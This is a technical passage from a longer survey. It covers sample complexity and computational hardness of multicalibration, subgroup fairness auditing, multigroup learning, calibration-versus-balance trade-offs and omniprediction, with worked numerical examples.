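Their own fairness measure avoids the problem of small groups by giving them less weight: it multiplies the gap between a group's rate of favourable decisions and the population's rate by the group's share of the population. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* objects that this neglects minorities. Suppose 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority get a favourable decision. The weighted gap is 0.147 if the minority is 30% of the population, but only 0.007 if it is 1%, although the minority's members fare equally badly in both cases.

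### What multicalibration adds

Learning a multicalibrated predictor takes more data than checking a finished one. The search-and-correct procedure reuses the same data after every correction, so the simple sum of chances no longer applies. Drawing a fresh sample for every correction would solve this, but at great expense. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead used techniques from differential privacy, which limit how much any one person's record can influence the result. A predictor that barely depends on any single record cannot overfit the sample much. For a class $\mathcal{G}$ with tolerance $\alpha$ and smallest group mass $\gamma$, they proved that a sample of order

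$$\frac{\log|\mathcal{G}|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}$$

is enough. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, this is 28 million times the logarithm, compared with 64 trillion times the logarithm for a simpler analysis.

The best possible rate remained unknown until *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) established it. The paper measures error by taking the bias at each predicted value $v$ within a group, adding up the absolute biases, and then taking the worst group:

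$$\max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \sum_v \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,g(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x) = v\}\,(v - y)\,]\,\bigr| \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{f(x) = v\}$ is 1 for people who receive the prediction $v$ and 0 for everyone else. Reaching error $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ examples, apart from logarithmic factors, and no method can do it with fewer. Converted to the same measure, the 2018 guarantee requires about $\varepsilon^{-7}$ examples.

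Ordinary calibration needs only about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ examples, because a predictor can achieve it by giving everyone the population's average approval rate, and that many examples are enough to estimate one average. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 examples rather than a million.

The proof that multicalibration needs more data constructs a population in which a predictor cannot be multicalibrated by averaging people together. For example, the population could have 100 equally common profiles in a row, with approval rates that rise along the row in small, irregular steps. Profiles with rates below any prediction $v$ are then at one end of the row, and those with rates above it are at the other. The proof constructs a small set of groups whose weighted combinations approximate every possible cut-off along the row. If errors at the two ends cancel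 overall, they still show up in some group, so a multicalibrated predictor has to be nearly right about each profile. Finding one profile's rate to within about 1 point takes about 10,000 respondents, so all 100 profiles take about a million. In general, $1/\varepsilon$ profiles need $1/\varepsilon^2$ respondents each, for a total of $\varepsilon^{-3}$.

This requires the number of groups to grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, although very slowly. If the number of groups stays fixed, the need for extra data eventually disappears. Three groups, for example, divide people into at most $2^3 = 8$ patterns of membership, and a developer can estimate the average for each pattern. This takes about $2^{|\mathcal{G}|}\varepsilon^{-2}$ examples, which is 80,000 for three groups at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Seven groups would take about 1.3 million, more than the general method needs.

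This measure weights a group's error by its mass, so protecting smaller groups requires a smaller $\varepsilon$. To keep the error within 10 percentage points for a group of mass 0.05, a developer has to set $\varepsilon = 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$, which makes $\varepsilon^{-3}$ 8 million. For a group of mass 0.01, $\varepsilon$ has to be 0.001, and $\varepsilon^{-3}$ is a billion.

### Fixed predictions and richer statistics

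The first methods to reach the $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rate produce randomised predictors, which can give two people with identical records different predictions. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, point out that this makes a predictor harder to audit and its results harder to reproduce. The best earlier method for fixed predictions needed about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ examples.

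Drawing one random prediction per profile and keeping it can destroy calibration. In one example, two profiles are equally common. People with the first profile never approve, and people with the second always do. The predictor gives the first profile a prediction of 1/3 two times out of three and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the second. A third of the people given 1/3 approve, as do two-thirds of those given 2/3, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. But once each profile keeps one of these two values, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

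The problem arises only for common profiles, and the data says most about those. Noarov and Roth therefore first compute a range of plausible approval rates for each profile, narrow for common profiles and wide for rare ones, and restrict the random predictions to values near that range. Fixing the predictions then changes little. For a common profile all the allowed values are close together, while a rare profile has little effect on any group's total. Their method needs about

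$$\frac{1/\varepsilon + \log|\mathcal{G}|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples, again ignoring constants and logarithms of $1/\varepsilon$. This matches the best randomised rate. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and all 3.5 billion combinations of 20 attributes, the numerator is $20 + 22$, so even billions of groups only about double the requirement.

A developer may also want to predict how much people's ratings vary, not only their average. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the calibration requirements on a predictor of variance alone can contradict each other. Suppose half of a population always rates a response 1 and the other half always rates it 2. The variance within each half is zero, so a predictor calibrated on both halves has to predict zero for everyone. But the variance of all the ratings together is 1/4, so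 this predictor is wrong for the whole population. Predicting the average and the variance together removes the conflict, because the two halves then receive different predictions.

The price is a steeper data requirement. With $k$ linked statistics, the number of combinations of values that a predictor has to tell apart grows like $\varepsilon^{-k}$, and each combination still needs about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ examples. Lu and colleagues proved that the total of $\varepsilon^{-(k+2)}$ is the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors:

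| Guarantee | Examples | At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration of the average | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 100 | 10,000 |
| Multicalibration of the average | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Average and mean absolute deviation | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Average, variance and skewness | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ | 100,000 | 10 billion |

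The counts leave out constants, so they show how the requirements grow rather than how many people to recruit.

### Choosing whom to ask

A developer could recruit members of small groups directly. Reaching 5,133 members of a 1% group through a random sample takes about 513,000 people, while recruiting only from that group takes 5,133. This helps less as the number of small groups grows. If a population consists of 100 separate groups of 1% each, recruiting 5,133 people from each again takes 513,300. Recruits from one group are also overrepresented in every other group they belong to, so the developer has to reweight the answers.

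*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a related choice in training on preferences. A language model guesses which of two responses each person would prefer. The developer can replace only 20% of the guesses with real answers and must choose which ones. The method estimates how wrong each guess is likely to be, using three other language models as a reference. It then picks the comparison where a real answer has the largest expected benefit, giving extra weight to people whose preferences the guesses represent badly and to members of a chosen target group.

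With 20% of the answers, the trained models achieved 75–86% of the average improvement in predicting preferences that a full set of real answers would bring. Choosing the comparisons where the guessing model was least certain achieved only 40–49% of that improvement. But the preferences were synthetic, and the team simulated data collection on existing datasets.

When members of the target group, a random 10% of people, counted double, they received more than a third of the real answers. The quality of their labels rose by 9–10 points, while average quality and quality for the worst-served people fell. After training, however, the weighting made almost no difference. On the two collections where Ding and colleagues compared four weightings, no measure of the trained models' predictions for people in the training data varied by more than 0.13 points, whereas the method beat random selection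 by at least 0.37. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking where the guesses were wrong, not from favouring particular people. A real minority might benefit more from being favoured, because a randomly chosen group has no distinctive preferences to learn.

They also proved that maximising average quality can leave one group badly served even when the budget could meet every group's minimum requirement. Suitable weights can fix this if the groups do not overlap, but the theorem does not cover overlapping groups.

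### Finding a violated group is a learning problem

Even with enough data, the developer has to find the groups on which the predictor fails. Combinations of 40 attributes make about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ groups. A program that checked a billion of them every second would take 385 years to complete one pass, and the search-and-correct procedure may need a new pass for each correction.

Any faster method has to avoid checking the groups one by one, and Kearns and colleagues showed that this amounts to solving a learning problem. In their version, the auditor looks for a group whose rate of favourable decisions differs from the population's. The auditor treats each decision as a label and tries to predict it from group membership.

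Suppose half the population gets a favourable decision, and a group of mass $m$ gets one at a rate of $1/2 + b$. Consider the rule that predicts a favourable decision for members and an unfavourable one for everyone else. It is right about a share $1/2 + b$ of the members. Because the overall rate is one half, non-members must have a rate slightly below one half, so the rule is right about more than half of them too. Altogether,

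$$\Pr(\text{rule is right}) = \frac12 + 2mb.$$

If half of a population gets a favourable decision, a group with a 70% rate has a gap of $b = 0.2$. If that group makes up $m = 0.1$ of the population, a rule that predicts favourable decisions for its members and unfavourable ones for everyone else is right 54% of the time. A weak agnostic learner finds rules that beat chance, so it can find groups that are treated differently. Conversely, any rule that is right 54% of the time defines a group with $mb = 0.02$, so an auditing algorithm can serve as a learner. Kearns and colleagues proved both directions with slightly weaker constants. The exact conversion used here follows from an identity in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024).

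For multicalibration, the same equivalence holds with the predictor's errors as labels. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues turn a multicalibration algorithm into a learner by running it on the learner's labels as if they were people's approvals. Suppose half of all labels are positive, but 70% are positive in some group of mass 0.1. A multicalibrated predictor must average 0.7 on that group and about 0.48 on everyone else, so that its overall average is 0.5. If the tolerance is zero, calibration ensures that guessing "positive" whenever the prediction exceeds one half is right at least 54% of the time, which makes this the better-than-chance rule that the learner had to find.

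### Which classes are hard

Because of this equivalence, any proof that a class is hard to learn also proves that it is hard to audit. Kearns and colleagues list three such classes: combinations of yes-or-no attributes, thresholds on a weighted sum of attributes, and thresholds on polynomials of limited degree. Under assumptions they call standard in complexity theory, each class has some data distributions on which no algorithm can audit it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues similarly show that, under cryptographic assumptions, the running time for multicalibration must in general grow at least as fast as $|\mathcal{G}|^t$ for some constant $t > 0$. The data requirement grows only with $\log|\mathcal{G}|$.

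These results do not apply to combinations of limited length. With at most four attributes per rule, even 100 attributes give only about 64 million groups, few enough to check one by one.

The results also concern the worst case, and ordinary learning algorithms often do well on real data even for classes that are hard in theory. Kearns and colleagues relied on this when they trained a classifier on a dataset about crime in US communities. They set up the training as a game in which one player repeatedly chose a classifier and the other looked for a group with an unusual false positive rate. The second player used linear regression as a quick substitute for a search guaranteed to find such a group. The groups were all those that could be defined by a threshold on a weighted sum of 18 protected attributes. The resulting classifiers had approximately equal false positive rates across the groups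 and still made useful predictions.

Hsu and colleagues object that such substitutes offer no guarantee. If regression finds a group that the classifier treats differently, anyone can confirm this by counting, but a violation may still exist even if regression finds no such group.

### When the data follows a bell curve

One way to obtain a guarantee is to assume something about the data. Hsu and colleagues studied halfspaces, which are thresholds on a weighted sum of features, in the case where the features are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. Even under this assumption, general halfspaces remain hard to audit.

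Their proof uses decisions that follow a hidden pattern. Each person's score is a weighted sum of their features, where the weights define a secret direction. Narrow stripes of width $T$ divide the range of scores. Apart from a little noise, only people in the lower half of each stripe get a favourable decision. Overall, half of the population gets one.

One group contains the people who score above $T/6$, and another contains those who score below $T/3$. Everyone belongs to at least one group, and people who score between $T/6$ and $T/3$ belong to both. Nearly all the people in the overlap get a favourable decision. Counting them twice pushes the groups' combined rate of favourable decisions above one half, so at least one group's rate must differ from the population's. An auditor who could detect this could tell the striped decisions from random coin flips.

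That task is a version of Learning With Errors, a problem whose difficulty protects several encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers. Hsu and colleagues assume that no algorithm can solve it in less than nearly exponential time. If so, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell whether an unfairly treated halfspace exists, even if it doesn't have to identify the group. But the gap hidden in the stripes shrinks as the number of features grows, so the proof doesn't rule out an efficient method for finding large gaps alone.

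Hsu and colleagues found a method with guarantees for halfspaces through the origin, which are groups of people whose weighted sum of features is above average. If all candidate groups are the same size, the gap in treatment depends directly on how well group membership predicts the decision, so an existing learning algorithm for such halfspaces can find a group whose gap is within $2\varepsilon$ of the largest. The algorithm needs about $d^{\,\mathrm{poly}(1/\varepsilon)}$ examples for $d$ features, where $\mathrm{poly}(1/\varepsilon)$ is some power of $1/\varepsilon$. Even if the exponent were only $1/\varepsilon$, 20 features and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would require $20^{10}$ examples, about 10 trillion.

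These groups always contain exactly half the population, so the method does not cover small minorities. Yes-or-no attributes also do not follow a bell curve. For data that might follow one, Hsu and colleagues point to tests for the properties such algorithms depend on. If the data passes and the audit finds no large gap, the auditor can guarantee that none exists among the halfspaces the audit covers. Hsu and colleagues consider combinations of attributes more natural for auditing but leave them to future work.

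### Protecting only the complete profiles

*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* proposes *differential fairness*, which avoids the search by comparing only complete profiles of the protected attributes. The ratio between any two profiles' probabilities of any given outcome must lie between $1/R$ and $R$, for some chosen $R$. With $R = 1.25$, this extends the 80% rule in US employment guidelines, which treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's rate as evidence of discrimination.

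Protecting the profiles also protects larger groups, such as all women or all religious people over 50, because a larger group's rate is a weighted average of its profiles' rates and so lies between the lowest and highest of them. For 20 attributes, an auditor checks 1,048,576 profiles instead of 3.5 billion groups, and only has to find the highest and lowest rates.

The same reasoning works for accuracy. If the average prediction is within 5 points of the approval rate for every profile, it is also within 5 points for every combination of attributes. But measuring the approval rate for every profile takes far more data. The sample of 513,000 people that was enough for groups of 1% averages about half a person per profile. If the attributes are independent and evenly split, 61% of profiles would have nobody in the sample, and 9% would have two or more people. By the earlier formula, estimating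 every profile's rate to within 5 points takes 3,511 people per profile, or 3.7 billion in total.

The paper offers a smoothed estimate that adds a small constant to each count when data are sparse. For a yes-or-no outcome, this gives a profile with no respondents a rate of 50%. The smoothing keeps the calculation from failing but adds no information, and in this example most of the estimated rates would not be based on data.

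The method is realistic when there are far fewer attributes. Under the same assumptions, 513,000 people are enough for eight attributes, which give 256 profiles and 6,561 combinations. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* is itself aimed at only about 4 to 32 profiles. In its experiment on US census data, which used race, gender and nationality, training for differential fairness lowered $R$ from 5.2 to 1.5 and accuracy from 83.9% to 81.1%. Those values of $R$ were calculated from the classifier's predicted probabilities. When calculated from its actual yes-or-no decisions, $R$ fell only from 8.3 to 5.0, so some outcome was still five times as likely for one profile as for another.

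## Which goals can be met for every group at once

A predictor can be accurate on billions of groups at once because the true approval rates satisfy the accuracy requirement for every group. Choosing responses is harder because two groups can want different ones. *Multigroup learning* requires one predictor or policy to do nearly as well on each group as the best option for that group in a fixed set. This standard can always be met for some measures of success, but for others it can't be met even with unlimited data.

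### One response for two groups

Suppose there are two equally large groups and two responses, A and B. Everyone in the first group approves only of A, and everyone in the second approves only of B. Each group's best response has a 100% approval rate within that group. If a developer shows A to everyone, the second group's approval rate is 0%. The developer could instead use a lottery that shows A with a fixed probability $q$ and B otherwise. The approval rate is then $q$ in the first group and $1 - q$ in the second, so at least one group has a rate of 50% or less.

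A policy that can use group membership can show A to the first group and B to the second, and both get 100%. The groups conflict only when everyone must receive the same response or the same lottery over responses.

Overlapping groups seem to bring the conflict back, because a person in two groups still receives only one response. Suppose these three sets of people are equally large:

| People | Approve of A | Approve of B |
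|---|---|---|
| Over 50, religious | 50% | 60% |
| Over 50, not religious | 90% | 20% |
| 50 or under, religious | 10% | 80% |

The best single response for people over 50 is A, with 70% approval. For religious people it is B, also with 70%. Religious people over 50, who belong to both groups, slightly prefer B. If they get B and the others get their favourites, approval is 75% among the over-50s and 70% among religious people, so both groups do at least as well as they would with their best single response.

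A group's approval rate is an average over its members, so giving each person the response that people with the same record approve of most often maximises every group's average at once. This makes groupwise guarantees about welfare possible. The standard is also modest, since a group's own best choice may please only 70% of its members.

### Which measures of success allow it

Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, asked which measures of success have this property. They measure failure by a *loss*, a number for how badly a predictor $h$ does on a population. Write $L_g(h)$ for the loss on group $g$, and $\mathcal{B}$ for the fixed set of rules that serves as the benchmark. A loss is *compatible* if, for every population, every group class, every benchmark set and every $\varepsilon > 0$, some predictor satisfies

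$$L_g(h) \le \min_{b \in \mathcal{B}} L_g(b) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } g \in \mathcal{G}.$$

A loss is always compatible if the best prediction for each person depends only on that person's features and outcome probability. Adding or removing other people then doesn't change that person's best prediction, so the same predictions are best for the over-50s, for religious people and for the whole population. Squared error meets this condition because the best prediction is the outcome probability. So does the share of wrong yes-or-no predictions, where the best prediction is "yes" whenever the probability is at least one half. Calibration error is not an average of individual losses, but it is also compatible because the true probabilities have zero calibration error on every group.

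Rothblum and Yona also proved the converse under an assumption they call *unambiguity*. This means that for a population containing only one kind of record, with a known outcome probability, exactly one prediction minimises the loss. Their proof uses a compatible loss and treats each single record, as well as the whole population, as a group. Each one-record group has a unique best prediction, so these groups determine the full predictor. Since the loss is compatible, this predictor must also be best for the whole population, so the best predictions can be found one record at a time.

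Without unambiguity, several predictions might be acceptable for a one-record group, so the group would no longer determine the answer. The condition on features and outcome probabilities would still be sufficient, but the proof would not show that it is necessary.

A loss that also penalises treating similar people differently can fail the condition. Rothblum and Yona give an example with three kinds of people:

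| Kind | Share of population | Correct decision | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | No | S |
| 2 | 10% | Yes | S and T |
| 3 | 10% | Yes | T |

The designer regards kinds 1 and 2 as alike. Let the loss be the share of wrong decisions plus the chance that two randomly drawn members are alike but get different decisions. In group S, saying no to everyone has a loss of 0.11, because it is wrong for one member in nine. Deciding every case correctly has a loss of 0.20, because 20% of pairs are alike but get different decisions. In group T, saying yes to everyone has a loss of zero, and saying no to kind 2 has a loss of 0.50. The loss is therefore lowest in group S when kind 2 gets a no, and in group T when kind 2 gets a yes. The best decision for kind 2 depends on how many people of kind 1 are in the group.

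When a loss is compatible and unambiguous, and can be estimated reliably from a sample, the amount of data needed to learn a suitable predictor grows only with the logarithms of the number of groups and the number of benchmark rules. But the guarantee is weak for a group if every benchmark rule does badly on it. Rothblum and Yona warn that a developer who wanted to disadvantage a group could choose such rules, or delete the features that identify its members.

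### When the same mistake counts differently

*Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (Blum and Lykouris, 2019) had already found a failure with a more familiar measure, the average of the false positive rate and the false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative outcome who were predicted to have a positive one, and the false negative rate is the share of people with a positive outcome who were predicted to have a negative one.

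Suppose groups A and B have 100 members each, with 20 people in both. The 80 people only in A all have positive outcomes, and the 80 only in B all have negative outcomes. Half of the 20 shared members have positive outcomes, but nothing in their records indicates which half.

Group A's own rule predicts positive for its 80 unshared members and negative for the 20 shared ones. It makes no false positives and misses 10 of the group's 90 positives, so the average of its false positive and false negative rates is $\tfrac12(0 + \tfrac19) = \tfrac1{18}$, or 5.6%. Group B's own rule predicts positive for the shared members and also averages 5.6%.

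A single predictor must use one probability $p$ of predicting positive for the shared members. These include all of A's negatives and all of B's positives, so A's false positive rate is $p$ and B's false negative rate is $1 - p$. One of these rates must be at least 50%, which puts that group's average error rate at 25% or more. Even with perfect predictions for everyone else, the two averages add up to $\tfrac59$ for any $p$, so the best compromise leaves both groups at 27.8%, five times what each could achieve alone.

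The groups conflict because the same mistake affects their error rates by different amounts. Group A has 10 negatives and group B has 90, so one false positive among the shared members adds $\tfrac1{10}$ to A's false positive rate but only $\tfrac1{90}$ to B's. The reverse is true for false negatives. If the error rate were instead the share of a group's members who are misclassified, each mistake among the shared members would add $\tfrac1{100}$ to both groups' rates, and the conflict would disappear.

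The average of the false positive and false negative rates is unambiguous only when outcomes are certain, although Rothblum and Yona treat it as unambiguous. For a single record with an uncertain outcome, predicting positive with probability $p$ gives a false positive rate of $p$ and a false negative rate of $1 - p$, so the average is one half whatever the prediction. Their characterisation therefore does not cover this loss, and the impossibility rests on the direct argument of Blum and Lykouris.

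Blum and Lykouris reach the goal for each group's error rate, even when people arrive one at a time in an arbitrary order. Each group supplies a rule that predicts only for its own members. For each person, the algorithm chooses among the rules of the groups that person belongs to, favouring those that have done well on the cases they covered. In the long run, no group could get a noticeably lower error rate by leaving and using its own rule, for example by setting up its own lender.

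A group can still gain by hiding one of its rules from the algorithm. Blum and Lykouris found a method that removes this incentive, but it runs a separate algorithm for every combination of groups, so the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of groups.

### Doing well or doing equally well

Multigroup learning compares how well a predictor does on each group with how well it could have done on that group. Many fairness criteria instead compare groups with each other, requiring equal error rates or equal rates of favourable decisions. Suppose the best available predictor is wrong about 2% of one group and 20% of another, whose outcomes are harder to predict. Multigroup learning allows these rates. Equal error rates would require the developer to deliberately get another 18% of the first group wrong, without helping anyone in the second.

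Blum and Lykouris consider this clearly inappropriate in medicine, where it could mean giving a majority worse treatment because there is too little data about a minority. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down" and criticises researchers for adopting strict egalitarianism, the view that only equality matters, without defending it.

Equality across groups becomes more restrictive as more groups are included. If every combination of attributes, including combinations that specify all of them, must have the same rate of favourable decisions, then decisions cannot depend on the attributes at all. By contrast, an accurate predictor can always use more information without breaking any accuracy requirement.

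Blum and Lykouris accept that comparing groups still makes sense where the people affected and the decision-maker want different things. In criminal justice, for example, a defendant wants to be released whether or not the prediction of reoffending is accurate. Comparisons can also reveal inequities that need a remedy outside the algorithm. A gap between 2% and 20% might mean that the developer collected too little data on the second group, and multigroup learning would not reveal this if every benchmark rule had the same weakness.

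*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that no finite list of equality tests can prove that a model is fair, because two groups can always differ in some way the tests don't measure. For example, two groups have the same average prediction if everyone in one gets 0.5 while half of the other gets 0 and half gets 1. A test of how much predictions vary would detect this difference but miss others. A list dense enough to leave no gaps would be subject to older impossibility results.

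### Calibration and equal error rates

The best known of those results grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Other analysts replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score usually cannot satisfy both sides. They required calibration within each group and also *balance*: people with a positive outcome must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people with a negative outcome. A short calculation shows the conflict. Let $\mu$ be a group's rate of positive outcomes, $a$ the average score of its members with positive outcomes, and $b$ the average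 score of the rest. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to $\mu$, so

$$\mu a + (1-\mu)b = \mu, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad 1 - a = \frac{1-\mu}{\mu}\,b.$$

Balance requires $a$ and $b$ to be the same in both groups. If the groups have different values of $\mu$, the equation can hold for both only when $b = 0$ and $a = 1$, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can hold approximately only when the groups' rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

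Hébert-Johnson and colleagues respond by adding a second city to their weather example. In the first city, the forecast was an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rained on eight. In the second, the forecast was 20% each day, and it rained on two. Both forecasts are calibrated, yet the average forecast for dry days was 80% in the first city and 20% in the second. This imbalance arises because the climates differ and nobody could tell in advance which days would be dry. The researchers therefore chose to strengthen calibration by extending it to many more groups rather than require balance, though they accept that equalising error rates is right in some contexts.

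Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out the exact trade-off. For any score that is calibrated over the whole population,

$$\text{imbalance} + \text{miscalibration} = \text{MSE} \times \bigl(\Pr(G \mid y = 1) - \Pr(G \mid y = 0)\bigr).$$

Imbalance is a weighted sum of the gaps in average score between people inside and outside group $G$ who had the same outcome. Miscalibration is a weighted sum of the gaps in outcome rate between people inside and outside $G$ who had the same score. MSE is the average squared error. The bracketed term is the group's share of positive outcomes minus its share of negative ones.

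In the weather example, the squared error is 0.16, and the first city has 80% of the rainy days and 20% of the dry ones. The total is $0.16 \times 0.6 = 0.096$, all of it imbalance. Forecasting 50% every day in both cities would remove the imbalance, but the squared error would rise to 0.25 and the total to 0.15, all of it miscalibration. More accurate forecasts would shrink the total. But gaps in opposite directions cancel in this identity, so a small total does not rule out large individual gaps.

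The conflict arises only when both requirements apply to the same output. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, point out that people often misread the theorem as ruling out calibrated scores together with decisions that have equal error rates. Suppose a developer shows a response to anyone whose predicted probability of approval is above 0.5:

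| | City residents | Country residents |
|---|---|---|
| Share who approve of the response | 60% | 40% |
| Prediction for those who see it | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Prediction for those who do not | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Approvers who do not see it | 20% | 20% |
| Disapprovers who see it | 20% | 20% |
| Average prediction among approvers | 0.74 | 0.61 |

The predictions are calibrated within each group, and the decisions have equal error rates. Balance fails only in the last row, which concerns the predictions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) shows that calibrated scores can lead to decisions with equal error rates if the features are informative enough, so better data makes the two goals easier to combine. Applied to COMPAS, the paper's method removed the differences in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated.

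This has drawbacks. Equal error rates generally require some decisions that are less accurate than the best available. In the table, being shown the response is also stronger evidence of approval in the city than in the country. The method may have to give the same score to people whose true probabilities differ, and if the group class contains a rule that separates those people, the score is no longer multicalibrated.

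### One predictor for people with different aims

The cutoff of 0.5 assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose instead that showing someone an unwelcome response is $k$ times as bad as withholding a welcome one. If the person approves with probability $p$, showing it has an expected cost of $k(1 - p)$ and withholding it has an expected cost of $p$. Showing it is therefore at least as good when

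$$p \ge \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

A developer who considers showing an unwelcome response as bad as withholding a welcome one uses a cutoff of 0.5 for the predicted chance of approval. One who considers it four times as bad uses 0.8. Both can use the same prediction. If someone has a predicted 70% chance of approving, the first developer shows the response and the second withholds it.

The two developers could not share a classifier trained for only one of them. Suppose the chance of approval is $x_1/(x_1 + x_2)$, where $x_1$ measures how much a person likes detail and $x_2$ how much they like brevity. The first developer should show a detailed response when $x_1 \ge x_2$, and the second should show one when $x_1 \ge 4x_2$. Someone who knows only which people pass the first test can't tell which of them pass the second.

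Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, proposed training one predictor that can serve all such users. It works like this:

1. The developer trains a predictor $f$ without knowing how anyone will use it.
2. A user chooses a loss $\ell(y, t)$, the cost of taking action $t$ when the outcome is $y$.
3. For each possible prediction $v$, the user finds the action that would be best if $v$ were the true probability: $k_\ell(v) = \arg\min_t\,[\,v\,\ell(1,t) + (1-v)\,\ell(0,t)\,]$.
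4. The user takes the action $k_\ell(f(x))$ for each person. This requires no further data or training.

The predictor is an *omnipredictor* for a family of losses if, for every loss in the family, these actions do nearly as well as the best rule in a benchmark set $\mathcal{B}$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y, k_\ell(f(x)))] \le \min_{b \in \mathcal{B}} \mathbb{E}[\ell(y, b(x))] + \varepsilon.$$

Gopalan and colleagues proved that multicalibration is enough if the benchmark rules take the place of groups. Among people who get the same prediction $v$, multicalibration ensures that no benchmark rule's output is correlated with the outcome, so each rule's average output is the same for people who approve and people who do not. If the loss is convex, meaning that the loss from an average action is never more than the average of the actions' losses, replacing a rule's varying actions with their average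 cannot increase the average loss. A single action for all these people therefore does at least as well as the rule. Since a fraction $v$ of them approve, the best single action is $k_\ell(v)$.

The argument works for convex losses that do not change too abruptly, but Gopalan and colleagues showed that it can fail for other losses. It also requires a lot of data because it relies on multicalibration. The method in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) requires much less data because it uses a weaker form of calibration.

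Omniprediction compares users' results over the whole population, but different users may be responsible for different people. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets each user choose both a loss and a group. In its medical example, an intensive-care doctor wants as few wrong yes-or-no predictions as possible for patients with a certain condition, while an actuary wants accurate probabilities for an age group. If a patient has a 30% risk of death, the doctor's best prediction is survival and the actuary's is 30%. The same predictor does nearly as well for each of them as the best benchmark rule for their loss and group. The allowed shortfall is $\varepsilon$ divided by the square root of the group's share of the population. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 0.02 for a quarter of the population and 0.10 for 1% of it.

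The method of Balakrishnan and colleagues relies on *step calibration*. Full multicalibration checks the bias at each predicted value separately. Step calibration instead adds up the errors of everyone in a group whose prediction is below a cutoff, for every possible cutoff. It does the same for the subset of these people on whom a benchmark rule's output is also below a cutoff. This is weaker than full multicalibration, but a decision based on a cutoff depends only on which side of it each person falls. The method needs about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ examples if predictions may be random and about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ if they are fixed, ignoring factors that grow with the logarithms of the numbers of groups and rules. The $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rate is the same as for learning with one loss and one group.

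### Good decisions from wrong predictions

Calibration is the usual route to omniprediction, but an omnipredictor's probabilities need not be right even on average. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues proved this in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (October 2026).

Their example resembles the earlier population in which people approve of a response exactly when they have an even number of yes answers. Each benchmark rule uses only one attribute, so none can capture this pattern, and predicting 0.5 for everyone is already an omnipredictor. Raising the prediction to 1 for everyone who approves, and leaving it at 0.5 for everyone else, gives another omnipredictor, because moving a prediction towards the truth never increases a user's expected loss. But the new predictor's average prediction is 0.75, while only 50% of people approve.

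Users of this predictor still make decisions at least as good as the benchmark's, but they cannot trust its probabilities to estimate how well a decision will turn out. For example, if a user measures squared error and considers predicting 1 for everyone, the predictor's probabilities give an expected loss of 0.25, but the real loss is 0.50.

*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) introduced a stronger guarantee, *loss outcome indistinguishability*, that rules this out. It compares real outcomes with simulated ones, drawn at random as if every prediction were the true probability. For each loss and each benchmark rule, the difference between the rule's loss and the predictor's loss must be nearly the same in both cases. For simulated outcomes, the predictions are the true probabilities, so no rule can beat the predictor's actions. No rule can then beat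 them by much on real outcomes, which makes the predictor an omnipredictor.

In the example, the rule that predicts 1 for everyone has a loss 0.125 higher than the predictor's on simulated outcomes and 0.375 higher on real ones, so the predictor fails the test.

The 2022 paper showed that calibration over the whole population together with multiaccuracy is enough to pass. Casacuberta and colleagues proved that a form of each is also necessary, under two mild conditions. The benchmark has to include rules that take the same action for everyone, and the loss has to have a *neutral action*, which gives the same loss whatever the outcome. Under squared error, predicting 0.5 is neutral because the loss is 0.25 whether the outcome is 0 or 1. Since a neutral action has the same loss on real and simulated outcomes, comparing the predictor with it shows that the predictor's own loss must be nearly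 the same on both, which is a form of calibration. Comparing the predictor with the other rules then gives a form of multiaccuracy.

### When people have to share an action

Omniprediction lets people share a prediction of a fact even if they disagree about how to act on it. The two developers above both need to know whether a person will approve of a response, so they can use the same prediction and each apply their own cutoff. But this works only if they care about the same fact. A third developer who wants to know whether the response will benefit the person in the long run needs a different predictor.

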